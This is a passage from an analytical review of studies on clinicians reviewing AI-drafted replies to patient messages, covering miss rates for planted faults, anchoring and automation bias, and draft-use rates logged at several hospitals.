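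The simulation is much better evidence about review itself, because measuring a miss rate doesn't require a control group. A health system that relies on physicians to catch bad drafts needs to know how often they do, whether or not they would have made the same mistakes without a draft. The lack of a control group matters when deciding whether turning the drafts off would make patients safer.

A small trial in Japan had the comparison groups that MedStar lacked. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, asked 17 eye doctors at Kyoto University Hospital to write discharge summaries and referrals for six invented patients with detailed simulated records. Eight doctors edited AI drafts, and nine wrote from the same templates without AI. Specialists who did not know how each document was produced then rated the doctors' documents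 and the unedited AI drafts. They rated the edited drafts above the documents written without AI in most respects, and rated the unedited drafts lowest in quality.

That is compatible with the MedStar result, because physicians in the simulation also improved the drafts. They corrected roughly a third of the 80 faulty replies, all of which would have gone out without review. Average quality can rise while most of the dangerous faults remain. The Kyoto tasks were also easier to check. The AI, a small Google model from early 2025, only had to extract facts from the record and put them in a template, and the doctors could compare each fact with the record in front of them. Takayama and colleagues did not plant faults, so their trial doesn't give a miss rate.

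### Twenty physicians, four faults

With only 20 physicians, chance could have affected the results substantially. If 13 of 20 miss a fault, the observed miss rate is 65%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result) is about 43% to 82%. For the ketoacidosis, which 15 missed, the interval is about 53% to 89%. Even a 43% miss rate would be poor for a safety check.

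The interval accounts only for chance in which physicians took part. Each of the 20 physicians reviewed all four faulty drafts, and a careless reviewer may miss several of them, so treating the simulation as 80 separate tests would wrongly give a much narrower interval.

The sample is also too small to rank the faults. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that check clinical notes, cites the simulation as showing that physicians caught omissions at about the same rate as objective errors, a quarter to a third of each. This is surprising because a missing diagnosis, unlike a typo, leaves nothing on the page to notice. But the simulation had only two faults of each kind, and the number of physicians who missed each fault differed by at most two. Even if omissions are considerably harder to catch, an experiment this small might well not detect the difference.

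The one physician who caught all four faults is similarly weak evidence that some reviewers are reliably careful. Suppose every physician had a 25% chance of catching the ketoacidosis and a 35% chance of catching each of the other three faults, and that each catch was independent. Each physician would then have about a 1% chance of catching all four (0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.25), and there would be roughly a one in five chance that at least one of the 20 did. This physician may have been exceptionally thorough or may have been lucky, and the researchers would have needed a second set of faulty drafts to tell which.

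The choice of faults may matter even more than the number of physicians, because a different four might have produced a very different average. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a paediatric emergency department where doctors reviewed AI-drafted discharge documents for real patients. They removed 18 of 22 statements that the record did not support, but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. In the same department, with the same software, they missed 18% of one kind of error and 73% of the other. The MedStar figure of two thirds is an average over a typo, an old vaccine rule and two emergencies, so it can't be assumed to hold for every fault.

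### Which way the artificial setting pushes the result

Several features of the simulation could have made physicians miss more than they would in a clinic. The patients were invented and the physicians knew nobody would be harmed, so they may have tried less hard. They took part remotely, where distractions are hard to control. They also had no full chart to consult, where a note about recent surgery might have made them worry about a clot, or a falling weight might have made them think of diabetes.

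The task also removed some protections that patients have in practice. The physicians' job was to review and edit drafts, whereas clinicians in live pilots ignored most drafts and wrote their own replies, which may have avoided the drafts' faults. In many clinics a nurse sees the message first, and a worried nurse or physician may call the patient instead of writing. The researchers measured what physicians did to the text, so the study provides little evidence about whether a real patient with these symptoms would have received a call.

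Other features probably made the faults easier to catch than they would be in practice:

- The physicians reviewed 18 messages for a study, knowing that AI had written the drafts. Biro and Ratwani cite research showing that primary care physicians receive almost 50 electronic messages from patients a day.
- A reader with the message, the draft and up-to-date medical knowledge had enough to find all four faults. None of them required the chart, unlike the outdated apixaban dose in the earlier example.
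- More than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. If serious faults are rarer in a clinic, physicians there have fewer reminders to stay alert.

Without a full chart, the physicians had fewer clues, but they also didn't have to catch the faults that take the most effort to find.

There is no good way to combine these effects, and the true miss rate in a clinic could be higher or lower than two thirds. But the result would be reassuring only if the artificial setting explained nearly all of the misses. If it explained half, physicians in a clinic would still send a third of such faulty drafts without fixing the fault.

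The miss rate applies only to faulty drafts, and the researchers chose how many of those to include, so we can't conclude from it that a third or two thirds of all AI-assisted replies are unsafe.

### Has anyone repeated it?

Simulations of AI-drafted replies are common, but very few measure the reviewer's performance, as this one did, instead of the draft's quality. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covered 23 studies up to early 2025, none of which tested whether clinicians would catch planted faults. In most, experts or patients rated replies, or researchers recorded how clinicians used drafts. Guo and colleagues later counted 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, most of them based on simulated or de-identified messages.

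Nobody appears to have repeated the MedStar test directly, and the closest later results come from other kinds of document. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* compares the MedStar figures with two studies from 2026. In Bedi and colleagues' study, clinicians who had the source document alongside found 50.4% of omissions, which the paper treats as an optimistic upper bound. In Shen and colleagues' study, twelve radiologists looked for missing words that a reader could detect from the text itself. They caught 61.8% on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%.

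Both groups did better than the MedStar physicians, who caught 25% to 35% depending on the fault, but both also had easier tasks. The clinicians in the first study could compare two documents, and the radiologists were looking for gaps in sentences. A physician answering a parent's message has no second document that mentions ketoacidosis and must think of it unprompted. The radiologists' results also suggest that reviewers differ greatly in skill or care, which the MedStar sample was too small to show.

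Biro and Ratwani also describe a companion simulation in which two AI scribes (programs that listen to a visit and write the clinical note) took notes on 11 scripted consultations, each performed by two pairs of people. The 44 draft notes contained 127 errors, most commonly omissions of something the patient or physician had said. Physicians took almost four and a half minutes to correct each note, and they would be unlikely to spend that long on every portal message if they received 50 a day.

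The MedStar drafts predate the models that health systems use now. A 2026 model would probably recognise a textbook case of ketoacidosis more often, so fewer faulty drafts would reach the physician. Physicians would not necessarily miss a smaller share of them, though. The remaining faults might be subtler, and Biro and colleagues suspected that even their participants had become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. A repeat with current drafts should include a second group of physicians who answer the same messages without drafts. It would need only 18 invented messages and a few dozen volunteers, so it would not be expensive.

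## Experiments that compare replies written with and without a draft

To learn whether an AI draft changes what a clinician tells a patient, researchers need to know what clinicians write when they have no draft. Records of edits don't show this, and they can make the review look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 patients write in, and five of the AI drafts include an instruction to come in the same day. Clinicians add that instruction to seven more drafts, so 12 patients receive it. If the same clinicians would have given it to 20 patients when writing from scratch, eight fewer patients are told to come in because of the drafts.

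Those eight people may not have needed a visit. Replies written without a draft aren't necessarily right, so the comparison alone can't show whether the changed advice was worse.

Comparisons of this kind are rare. Only a handful of the 23 studies that Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) covered in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* compared edited drafts with replies that clinicians had written alone.

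### Six oncologists and 100 simulated patients

The best-known comparison is *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), which reports a 2023 test of GPT-4 from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who audited Stanford's drafts.) GPT-4 generated 100 fictional cancer patients, each with a short record and a message, based on examples by an oncologist, who then corrected the results. Six radiation oncologists each answered 26 messages from scratch. They then edited GPT-4's drafts for 26 messages and filled in a survey after each one.

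Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2023) report in *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance*, an earlier and fuller account of the experiment, that the second batch of messages was new to each physician. The unaided and edited replies to a given message therefore came from different physicians, so the study can only compare the two sets of replies as a whole.

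The instructions to the physicians included a sample case of a 55-year-old man with lung cancer who was two weeks into chemotherapy and radiation and felt unusually tired. The sample reply written without a draft asked whether he had other symptoms and which tasks he was struggling with, then explained that fatigue usually peaks a week or two after treatment ends. GPT-4's draft asked no questions, but gave five numbered tips on topics such as rest, exercise and diet, and told him to report any worsening.

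### What the 7.1% counts

In the most quoted result, physicians judged that the draft could have caused severe harm if a clinician had sent it unedited in 11 of 156 survey assessments (7.1%), and that it could have caused death in one (0.6%). The 156 assessments covered 100 drafts, because two physicians assessed each of 56 drafts and one physician assessed each of the other 44. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that includes Brigham and Women's, presented both percentages in its news release as shares of the AI's responses rather than of the physicians' assessments, and AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT-4 not reliable in cancer patient messaging* repeated them in that form.

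At least one physician saw a potential for severe harm or death in somewhere between 6% and 12% of the drafts. The published figures do not give the exact number, but the 12 assessments that raised this concern would cover six drafts if two physicians flagged the same draft every time, and 12 drafts if they never did. *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, from Harvard Medical School's AIM Program, gives a figure of 7.7%, which matches the 12 assessments divided by 156.

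In the survey, physicians rated how serious the harm would be *if* the unedited draft did cause harm. They rated the likelihood of harm separately, and answered "low" in 128 of the 156 assessments (82%). A physician could therefore choose "severe harm" for a draft that seemed very unlikely to hurt anyone, so 7.1% is not the probability that an unedited draft would seriously injure a patient.

The figure counts only dangers that a physician noticed while reviewing the draft, so it isn't a miss rate either. In the MedStar simulation, most physicians missed each planted fault. But physicians who fill in a form about harm after every message probably look harder for it than usual.

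Most of the drafts that physicians judged harmful were wrong about the urgency of the patient's problem or failed to convey it. Wrong medical facts were a smaller problem. Researchers planted the same kind of error in the two emergencies in the MedStar simulation, but GPT-4 made these errors on its own.

### Edited replies that resembled the drafts

The physicians' unaided replies averaged 34 words and GPT-4's drafts averaged 169. The edited replies averaged 160 words, nearly five times as long as the unaided ones. They were also harder to read, scoring 46 on the Flesch scale, where a higher score means easier text. The unaided replies scored 67 and the drafts 45.

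Length is a poor measure of clinical judgement, so the researchers also coded each reply for ten kinds of content. Under their rules, telling a patient to come to the clinic today counts as recommending an urgent visit, but telling a patient to go to the emergency department if the pain gets worse counts only as a contingency plan, because the patient stays home for now.

By this coding, the overall mix of content in the edited replies did not differ significantly from that of the drafts (p = 0.81) but clearly differed from that of the unaided replies (p < 0.0001). A high p-value doesn't prove that the edited replies and the drafts had the same content, but the contrast between the two results is large. Physicians writing alone more often promised to do something themselves, such as order a test or prescribe a medicine. Edited replies, like the drafts, more often contained long explanations,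 advice on managing symptoms at home and contingency plans.

Edited replies also recommended urgent visits less often, though this difference is less certain. Because 56 messages had two replies of each kind, the researchers ran the comparison twice, using a different reply from each pair. The difference was statistically significant in one run (p = 0.018) but not in the other (p = 0.177).

### Useful education or displaced judgement

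The physicians may have kept material that was good for patients but that they had no time to write themselves. They judged 58% of the drafts acceptable without changes. An oncologist with a full inbox will not type 130 words about fatigue, but may leave them in a draft if they are correct. Patients may like such replies too. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues reviewed, 1,455 respondents from a patient advisory committee preferred lightly edited AI replies to physicians' own, even on serious topics.

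The other interpretation is *anchoring*, in which the first answer a person sees influences the answer they give. On this view, the physicians adopted GPT-4's assessment of the patient, rather than just borrowing its wording for a decision they had already made. Danielle Bitterman, the study's corresponding author, told AuntMinnie that physicians might take on the model's reasoning.

Both interpretations could be right, for different kinds of content. The effort of typing is enough to explain why long explanations appear only when GPT-4 has supplied them. It can't explain why physicians promised fewer tests and prescriptions, or why they may have called in fewer patients, since adding "please come in today" to a draft takes a few seconds. Some physicians may have seen a contingency plan in the draft and decided that it was enough. That would still be a clinical judgement, but perhaps not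 one they would have made without the draft.

The agreement between physicians gives a closer view. For the messages that two physicians answered, Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.10 for the unaided replies and 0.52 for the edited ones. The average conceals large differences:

| Content of the reply | Kappa, unaided replies | Kappa, edited drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive education | −0.02 | 0.90 |
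| Contingency plan | −0.08 | 0.70 |
| Advice on managing at home | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Non-urgent visit | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Urgent visit | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Action by the physician, such as ordering a test | −0.12 | −0.02 |

With GPT-4 drafts, the physicians agreed more about education but less about urgent visits, which suggests that they did not all adopt GPT-4's view of urgency. Some physicians probably added an urgent visit to a draft that lacked one while others did not, so the patient's instructions depended on which physician replied. With only 56 messages, chance could also explain the drop in agreement.

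Other results also suggest that the physicians resisted the drafts to some extent. They made larger changes to drafts that they considered harmful or unacceptable, and "to come in" was among the phrases they added most. The researchers had not told them that AI wrote the drafts, and they thought a human had written 31% of them. They changed drafts more when they believed that AI had written them, which could mean that they distrusted AI or just that the worse drafts were easier to recognise as AI.

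A more direct test of anchoring would be whether physicians think a patient less ill when they see a reassuring draft. The survey asked in both rounds whether the patient was having a severe medical event, but the 2023 account reports the answers inconsistently. According to its text, physicians agreed in 22% of cases when writing alone and 34% when editing, which would count against anchoring. Its supplementary table gives 33% and 22%, which would support it.

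Practice or fatigue may also have affected the results, because all six physicians wrote first and edited later. Hu and colleagues marked the study down on two of five quality criteria: the representativeness of the participants and the control of confounding factors.

### The same doctors before and after seeing a draft

*A Comparative Study of Responses to Retina Questions* (Tailor, Dalvin and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to showing how a draft changes one person's reply. In the summer of 2023, 13 retina specialists each wrote answers to one or two common patient questions, 21 in all. They then received GPT-4's answers to the same questions and edited them.

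The specialists first wrote what they thought the patient should know, in answers averaging 139 words. They then edited GPT-4's answers, which averaged 282 words, and were content to send versions averaging 290. Differences between doctors can't explain the increase, because the same doctors produced both sets. But the researchers did not compare the advice in the two sets, so the specialists may have kept extra explanation without changing their minds about anything.

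Colleagues who did not know the source of each answer rated GPT-4's drafts 3.68 out of 5 for quality, the specialists' edited versions of those drafts 3.86, and the specialists' own answers 3.23. The edited versions were rated significantly higher than the specialists' own answers, but not significantly higher than the unedited drafts.

*EyeGPT for Patient Inquiries and Medical Education* found a much larger benefit from combining the two.

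In the 2024 EyeGPT study, which used a model built for eye care, judges chose the best of three answers to each of 120 questions. For accuracy, they chose the answer from an ophthalmologist with AI help 94 times, the answer from an unaided ophthalmologist 14 times and the model's own answer 12 times. Picking only the best answer exaggerates small differences, though, because a source whose answers are always slightly better wins every comparison.

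*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, compared cases prepared by an AI system with cases prepared by nurse practitioners, physician assistants or less experienced physicians. In 60 simulated consultations, the AI or one of these clinicians interviewed the patient and drafted a message, and an experienced physician then reviewed the case notes and the draft. The final decisions were better when the AI had prepared the case. If reviewers corrected every error, the final quality would hardly depend on who prepared the case, so their decisions evidently depend a good deal on the material they receive. Part of the advantage may have come from the AI's more thorough interviews, which gave the reviewers better information.

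### Nine eye surgeons and 144 questions about cataracts

The cataract study by Sharma and colleagues is more recent and better controlled than the Boston one. It took place at two branches of an Indian eye hospital in June and July 2025 and used drafts from GPT-4o. Real patients had asked a chatbot the 144 questions. Three doctors answered each question. One wrote from scratch, one edited a draft directly, and one told the model how to revise its draft. Each of the nine doctors used all three methods, in random order. Two doctors from another group then rated each answer without knowing which method had produced it.

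| | Writing from scratch | Editing the draft | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and completeness | Lowest | Significantly higher than writing | Significantly higher than writing, similar to editing |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Average length, in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Drafts the doctor changed | – | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
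| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Mental and physical demand, as rated by the doctors | Highest | In between | Lowest |

Here the drafts made the answers safer. The unaided answers were only about 15 words long, and short answers leave things out. One answer told a patient to resume daily activities after surgery, with no exceptions. Raters considered it inaccurate and potentially harmful, and another of the surgeons would forbid swimming for a month. One doctor said that when writing alone she always worried about forgetting something, especially when a patient asked for a full list of dos and don'ts.

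Direct editing saved time only when the doctors left the draft unchanged. When they changed it, they took about as long as when they wrote from scratch. The averages imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each unchanged draft, which is enough time to read 60 words but not to look anything up.

The doctors also named their preferred method, but Sharma and colleagues do not report how many chose each. In discussion, one doctor disliked direct editing because any new sentence had to match the AI's polished grammar, while others found it hard to predict how the model would interpret an instruction. In five cases the model did something the doctor had not asked for, such as deleting the second sentence instead of the third. Three doctors who had worked on their phones all preferred giving instructions over editing text on a small screen.

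### Advice that was "not completely wrong"

Sharma and colleagues describe several of the doctors' comments as signs of automation bias. One draft said a patient could wash their hair in the bath after one week. The doctor reviewing it would have said two weeks, but left the draft unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". A few others admitted skipping small corrections to match local practice when a draft seemed good enough. Another doctor said the AI's answers "can manipulate our thinking".

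The doctor who accepted the draft's figure of one week had read the draft, noticed the disagreement and decided that it did not matter, so a warning to read more carefully would not have changed the reply. The patient still received different advice because of the draft. A log would show only that the draft was sent unchanged, and an auditor would probably find nothing wrong with it.

Small changes like this could make advice more uniform across a hospital. One surgeon welcomed that, saying that a hospital's doctors should all give the same date for a follow-up visit. Another objected that advice about swimming should depend on whether the patient swims in a city pool or a village well. The rise in agreement among the Boston oncologists could likewise be good or bad, since doctors can agree on an answer that doesn't suit the patient.

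Some corrections were incomplete. A patient asked whether the surgeon would put a needle in their eye, and the draft said no. One doctor changed this to say that some steps do use needles. A second doctor, who edited by giving the model instructions, only had it remove the false sentence, so that reply would not have told the patient about the needles.

The raters did not assess any unedited drafts, so the study can't show how much the doctors' changes improved the drafts. The raters could also have guessed from length which answers came from AI, and may have given credit for detail that patients would not want. The doctors themselves spent much of their effort shortening the drafts.

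### Why the drafts helped in one study and raised concern in the other

Clinicians had to make different kinds of decisions in the cataract and cancer studies. Most cataract questions had a standard answer that applied to nearly everyone, and the main danger was leaving part of it out, which a draft helps prevent. Many of the cancer patients had new symptoms, and the physician had to decide how soon somebody should examine them. A draft that treats such a message as a request for information may distract the physician from that decision. Newer models may produce such drafts less often, but there is little evidence for this. In the 2026 Mayo comparison, Cao and colleagues found far better drafts for radiation oncology, but they did not compare edited drafts with replies written without one.

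Some evidence suggests that clinicians don't always adopt an AI's assessment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some real patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. When the researchers tried to tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used it, they did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. But those specialists met the patients, asked their own questions and could examine them. A clinician who answers a portal message usually has only the text and the chart, and so has less independent information for checking the AI's draft.

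### From simulated questions to a real inbox

Both experiments left out much of the work of answering a real message. The oncologists received a summary of the patient's diagnosis, treatment and medicines, and the eye surgeons answered general questions that were not about a particular patient. Neither group had to search a chart for details such as a recent dose change. They also had no other messages waiting, and their mistakes could not harm a patient.

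Clinicians in these experiments could not phone patients, although they could promise that someone would. In the Boston study, some unaided replies said that a colleague would call or take over the task. Such statements were apparently missing from the edited replies, as GPT-4's drafts never contained them. At a health system such as Emory, where staff should phone patients who have worrying symptoms, this omission could matter more than any change in wording.

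In practice, clinicians can ignore a draft, and they usually do. They presumably use drafts mostly when they already agree with them, which would make anchoring rarer than in an experiment where everyone has to start from the draft. Even within the experiment, the eye surgeons deleted the whole draft and started again when they strongly disagreed with it.

Data from live clinics rarely show whether a draft changed a clinician's reply, because they seldom include an unaided reply to the same message. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that clinicians in a Dutch hospital who made real use of a draft kept about 86% of its words. This percentage doesn't show whether those clinicians chose drafts that matched what they already planned to say or relied on the drafts to determine what they said.

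## How often drafts are used, edited or sent unchanged in live clinics

In a live clinic, the health record system logs whether a clinician started a reply from the AI draft or from a blank page. Some health systems also keep the draft, so researchers can compare it with the message the patient received. These logs cover far more messages than any experiment, and they record clinicians answering their own patients. Nearly all the published logs date from 2023 and 2024.

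### NYU Langone, October 2023 to August 2024

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, one of the larger studies, followed 75 health professionals at NYU Langone in New York. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, they received more than 55,000 patient messages over ten months and chose "Start with Draft" 19.4% of the time when the tool showed them a draft.

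TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reported that about a fifth of providers chose the draft, but 19.4% is the share of drafts used, not of providers. All 75 people could have used about one draft in five, or 15 could have used nearly every draft and the other 60 none. In the second case, the patients of those 15 would depend heavily on how well their clinicians review drafts, and the overall rate would not show this.

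The tool wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. If that percentage applies to all 55,000 messages, staff wrote about 11,000 replies. The published 19.4% is presumably the share of replies that staff started from a draft, because if it were a share of all drafts, staff would have used a draft for almost every reply. On that reading, staff started about 2,100 replies from a draft, which is about 4% of the drafts the tool produced.

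Use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% as the health system refined its prompts, most clearly among physicians. The average for the whole period is close to 20%, so the increase probably came early, or most of the messages came late. The new prompts may well have caused the increase, but no group kept the old prompts for comparison, and staff may also have become used to the tool.

Staff generally preferred drafts that were short, readable and informative. Physicians tended to prefer concise, neutral text, while support staff were more receptive to warmth. These preferences are reasonable, but they have little to do with whether a draft is correct. For example, a clinician may choose a three-sentence draft that is short because it leaves out a warning.

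The drafts may also change who reviews them, which use rates don't show. According to TechTarget, the NYU researchers observed that more messages could go to support staff instead of physicians. In Colorado, 9 of 12 nurses told English and colleagues that they could handle more messages without forwarding them. That saves physicians work, but the only person reviewing some drafts then has less training in diagnosis than a physician.

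### Earlier pilots and other deployments

Better prompts did not increase use everywhere. In *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024) followed 27 physicians at UW Health in Wisconsin from April to December 2023. The team replaced its original prompt in August. To write the new one, they had ChatGPT paraphrase a prompt 20 times, kept the five versions that a language model scored as most predictable, and added sample replies. They picked the version whose output was closest to a set of reference answers.

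The physicians gave a thumbs down to 8.2% of the new drafts, compared with 12.0% before. But they used a smaller share of them, 549 of 3,723 (14.7%), down from 778 of 3,882 (20.0%). Afshar and colleagues suggest that physicians may have formed an opinion of the tool early and stuck to it. If so, the use rate partly reflects the quality of drafts they saw months earlier.

In December 2023, UW Health added 17 nurses and gave staff more training. Over the next two months, the enlarged group used 920 of 2,573 drafts, or 35.8%. The nurses probably account for much of the increase, but the paper doesn't give separate rates for nurses and physicians, and the training came at the same time.

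*Poetic or Prosaic* describes 30 primary care physicians at another large academic health system. After the prompts improved, they kept more of the wording of the drafts they used, but they used drafts less often as the year went on. At the other end of the range, *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) reports a mean use rate of 38% among 323 clinicians and support staff in 13 specialties.

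The Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, covers 100 clinicians at the university hospital in Groningen, who started 58% of their replies from a draft. The newest log comes from the Charité hospital in Berlin. In *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation*, Roller, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that fills in fixed templates for kidney transplant patients instead of writing free-form answers to their questions.

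| Setting | Period | Model | Denominator | Use rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 162 clinicians | July–August 2023 | GPT-4 | Replies with a draft available, averaged over clinicians | 20% |
| UW Health, 27 physicians | April–December 2023 | GPT-4 | 7,605 drafts generated | 17.5% |
| UW Health, after adding 17 nurses | December 2023–February 2024 | GPT-4 | 2,573 drafts generated | 35.8% |
| UCHealth, Colorado, 166 users | September 2023–March 2024 | GPT-4 | 21,323 drafts generated | 12% |
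| *Poetic or Prosaic*, 30 physicians | September 2023–August 2024 | A GPT model in Epic | 21,073 drafts presented | 11% |
| *An AI-Powered Strategy*, 323 clinicians and support staff | August 2023–July 2024 | GPT-4 | Drafts generated, mean rate | 38% |
| NYU Langone, 75 staff | October 2023–August 2024 | A generative AI tool in the record system | Cases where the tool showed a draft | 19.4% |
| Groningen, 100 clinicians | March–June 2024 | GPT-4 | 919 replies sent | 58% |
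| Charité, Berlin, three main nurses | May 2024–March 2026 | Fixed templates | 22,157 suggestions generated | 75.9% |

The logs of language model drafts in the table all end by August 2024, so they are weak evidence of how clinicians treat today's drafts. In the 2026 Mayo comparison, Cao and colleagues found that the in-house drafts seemed to need much less editing than Epic's, but the clinicians were rating drafts rather than answering patients. Still, if drafts in ordinary use become as good as the in-house ones, clinicians will probably use far more than a fifth of them.

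### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The main problem with comparing the usage rates in the table is that they depend on which drafts are counted, so a fivefold difference doesn't mean Groningen's drafts were five times as good as Colorado's. In *Poetic or Prosaic*, the model generated 66,200 drafts, the software presented 21,073 of them to physicians, and the physicians used 2,264. That is 11% of the drafts presented but only 3% of those generated.

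Colorado's 12% is a share of all drafts generated, including some, presumably, for messages that needed no written reply. If staff replied in writing to 60% of the messages, they used a draft for 20% of their replies, which would match NYU. If they replied to 30%, they used a draft for 40% of their replies.

Stanford's reported use rates also depend on its method of averaging over clinicians, especially in small groups. Physicians and advanced practice practitioners in gastroenterology and hepatology had an average use rate of 24%, but each had a draft available for only about 13 replies and used about one, so together they used under 9% of the available drafts.

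Use also varied by role, but not consistently. In primary care at Stanford, clinical pharmacists used 44% of their drafts and nurses 11%, although there were only four nurses. In gastroenterology, nurses used 29%. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* found higher use among clinicians (43%) than among scheduling staff (33%). Clinicians at Groningen all completed a course before they got access, so they may have been keener than their colleagues. Even there, use ranged from 21% of replies in oncology to all 27 replies in orthopedics.

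Sites also define use differently. Most count a draft as used when a clinician clicks the button that opens it for editing, even if the clinician then deletes everything and types a new reply.

The Groningen researchers tried to correct for this by comparing the words of each draft with those of the reply, using two standard scores. ROUGE-1 is meant to give the share of the draft's words that reappear in the reply, and BLEU-1 the share of the reply's words that match the draft. The researchers treated a BLEU-1 score below 10% as a sign that the clinician had discarded the draft, perhaps after opening it by mistake. By that rule, clinicians kept a meaningful amount of text in 227 of the 529 replies they had started from a draft. That is 25% of all 919 replies, compared with the 58% that were started from a draft.

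The two scores are hard to reconcile, though. For the 302 drafts that clinicians supposedly discarded, the median BLEU-1 was 1% but the median ROUGE-1 was 58%. A typical draft had 50 words and a typical reply 37. If 58% of the draft's words (29 words) reappeared in a 37-word reply, then most of the reply came from the draft, and BLEU-1 should be far above 1%. Replies that clinicians started from a blank page had a ROUGE-1 of only 16%, which also suggests that many of the 302 drafts contributed something. One of the scores is probably wrong, so the share of replies that drew on a draft could be from 25% to 58%.

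### How much clinicians change the drafts they use

The Wisconsin study is the most informative about drafts sent almost as the model wrote them. Clinicians sent 202 drafts with few or no changes. The paper reports this as 2.6%, a figure Hu and colleagues repeat in their review, but that is a share of all 7,605 drafts, including the thousands that nobody used. The physicians used 1,327 drafts and sent about 15% of those with few or no changes, so the 2.6% figure doesn't show that clinicians almost always make real changes to the drafts they use.

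| What happened to the 1,327 used drafts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identical or nearly identical to the reply sent | 202 | 15% |
| Similar | 502 | 38% |
| Different | about 623 | 47% |

The paper groups heavily edited drafts with unused ones, so the last row is the total minus the first two rows.

Afshar and colleagues defined the categories by edit distance, on a scale where 1 means that the two texts are the same. Scores of at least 0.975 count as "nearly identical", and scores from about 0.667 up to that point count as "similar". In the invented apixaban draft, correcting only the outdated dose would give a score of about 0.99 ("nearly identical"), while deleting only the polite opening would give about 0.74 ("similar"). The "nearly identical" category can therefore include corrections that protect the patient, even though it may seem to show clinicians approving drafts without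 proper review.

In the cataract experiment by Sharma and colleagues, the surgeons who edited directly left 76% of the drafts unchanged, compared with 15% in Wisconsin. The surgeons had easier questions and drafts from a newer model, so the two rates are not a fair comparison of how carefully each group reviewed the drafts.

Clinicians' opinions suggest that much of the editing in live clinics was substantial. In Colorado, only 5 of 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians agreed that significant edits were rarely needed. But substantial edits may still concern tone or scheduling. Hu and colleagues report that UC San Diego physicians in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* complained that drafts were too nice and suggested appointments too often. Replacing "please schedule a visit" with a direct answer changes the patient's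 care, but it doesn't necessarily mean the draft was unsafe.

Some of the San Diego physicians kept the draft's pleasantries but rewrote its clinical content, which suggests that they were reading that content closely. Edit distance measures how much of the text changed, so it would not show whether a physician had rewritten the clinical content or only the pleasantries.

An edit can be hard to classify even when both the draft and the sent reply are available, as one exchange from Groningen shows. A patient with a stomach infection asked when to send in a stool sample. The draft said that norovirus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and advised waiting until then. The doctor expressed sympathy, named the test (calprotectin, which measures inflammation in the bowel), told the patient to wait four weeks and explained what would follow if the result was high. The extra week could be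 a correction, a precaution or just that doctor's habit, but a log would record only that most of the words had changed.

### Reminders and warnings in Berlin

The Charité log separates messages by type in more detail than any of the American studies in the table. Each night the software checks a copy of the patient database and suggests messages, which telemedicine nurses can send unchanged, modify or discard. Over 22 months, the nurses sent 72.2% of the suggestions unchanged and modified 3.7%.

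| Type of message | Suggestions | Sent unchanged | Modified | Not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder | 4,949 | 90.4% | 7.5% | 2.2% |
| Reminder to send missing measurements | 14,240 | 77.6% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Warning about an abnormal value | 2,968 | 16.3% | 4.1% | 79.6% |

Sending an appointment reminder unchanged is hardly a failure of review, because the nurse needs to check little more than the date. A missed error could more easily hurt someone in a message about an abnormal value, and the nurses left four out of five suggestions for those messages unused.

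The nurses had good reason to be selective, because the software worked from data copied at 4 a.m. and a suggestion could be out of date by the time they saw it. Roller and colleagues read 20 modified messages of each type. In the warnings, nurses had added facts about the patient, mentioned earlier phone calls and sometimes made the advice more urgent. Some changes depended on knowledge of the patient's situation that the software lacked. Changes to the reminders were mostly to wording, such as a birthday greeting.

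When the nurses did use a suggested warning, however, they left it unchanged about 80% of the time. That may be fine, since one sample warning only told the patient that their temperature was too high and asked whether the reading was correct. Such a message is hard to get wrong, though a nurse might reasonably prefer to phone a transplant patient with a fever.

Overall use rose from 55–66% in the first months to around 90% at the end. Roller and colleagues interpret this as a sign of growing familiarity and trust. The nurses may have learned correctly that the reminders were reliable, or they may have begun to check them less. Someone would have to check the messages independently to find out, and the study did not count errors.

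### What low use says about review

The low use rates are somewhat reassuring. Clinicians who reject four drafts out of five are apparently not accepting whatever the model writes, and the Stanford audit by Chen and colleagues found fewer errors per draft among those clinicians used than among those they discarded.

But clinicians have other reasons not to use a draft. The message may need a phone call, a prescription or no response. The draft may be too long or miss the patient's question, or the clinician may be able to type a two-line answer faster than they can read the draft. The NYU researchers suggest that drafts often didn't fit the clinic's workflow well and that reviewing a constant stream of them took mental effort.

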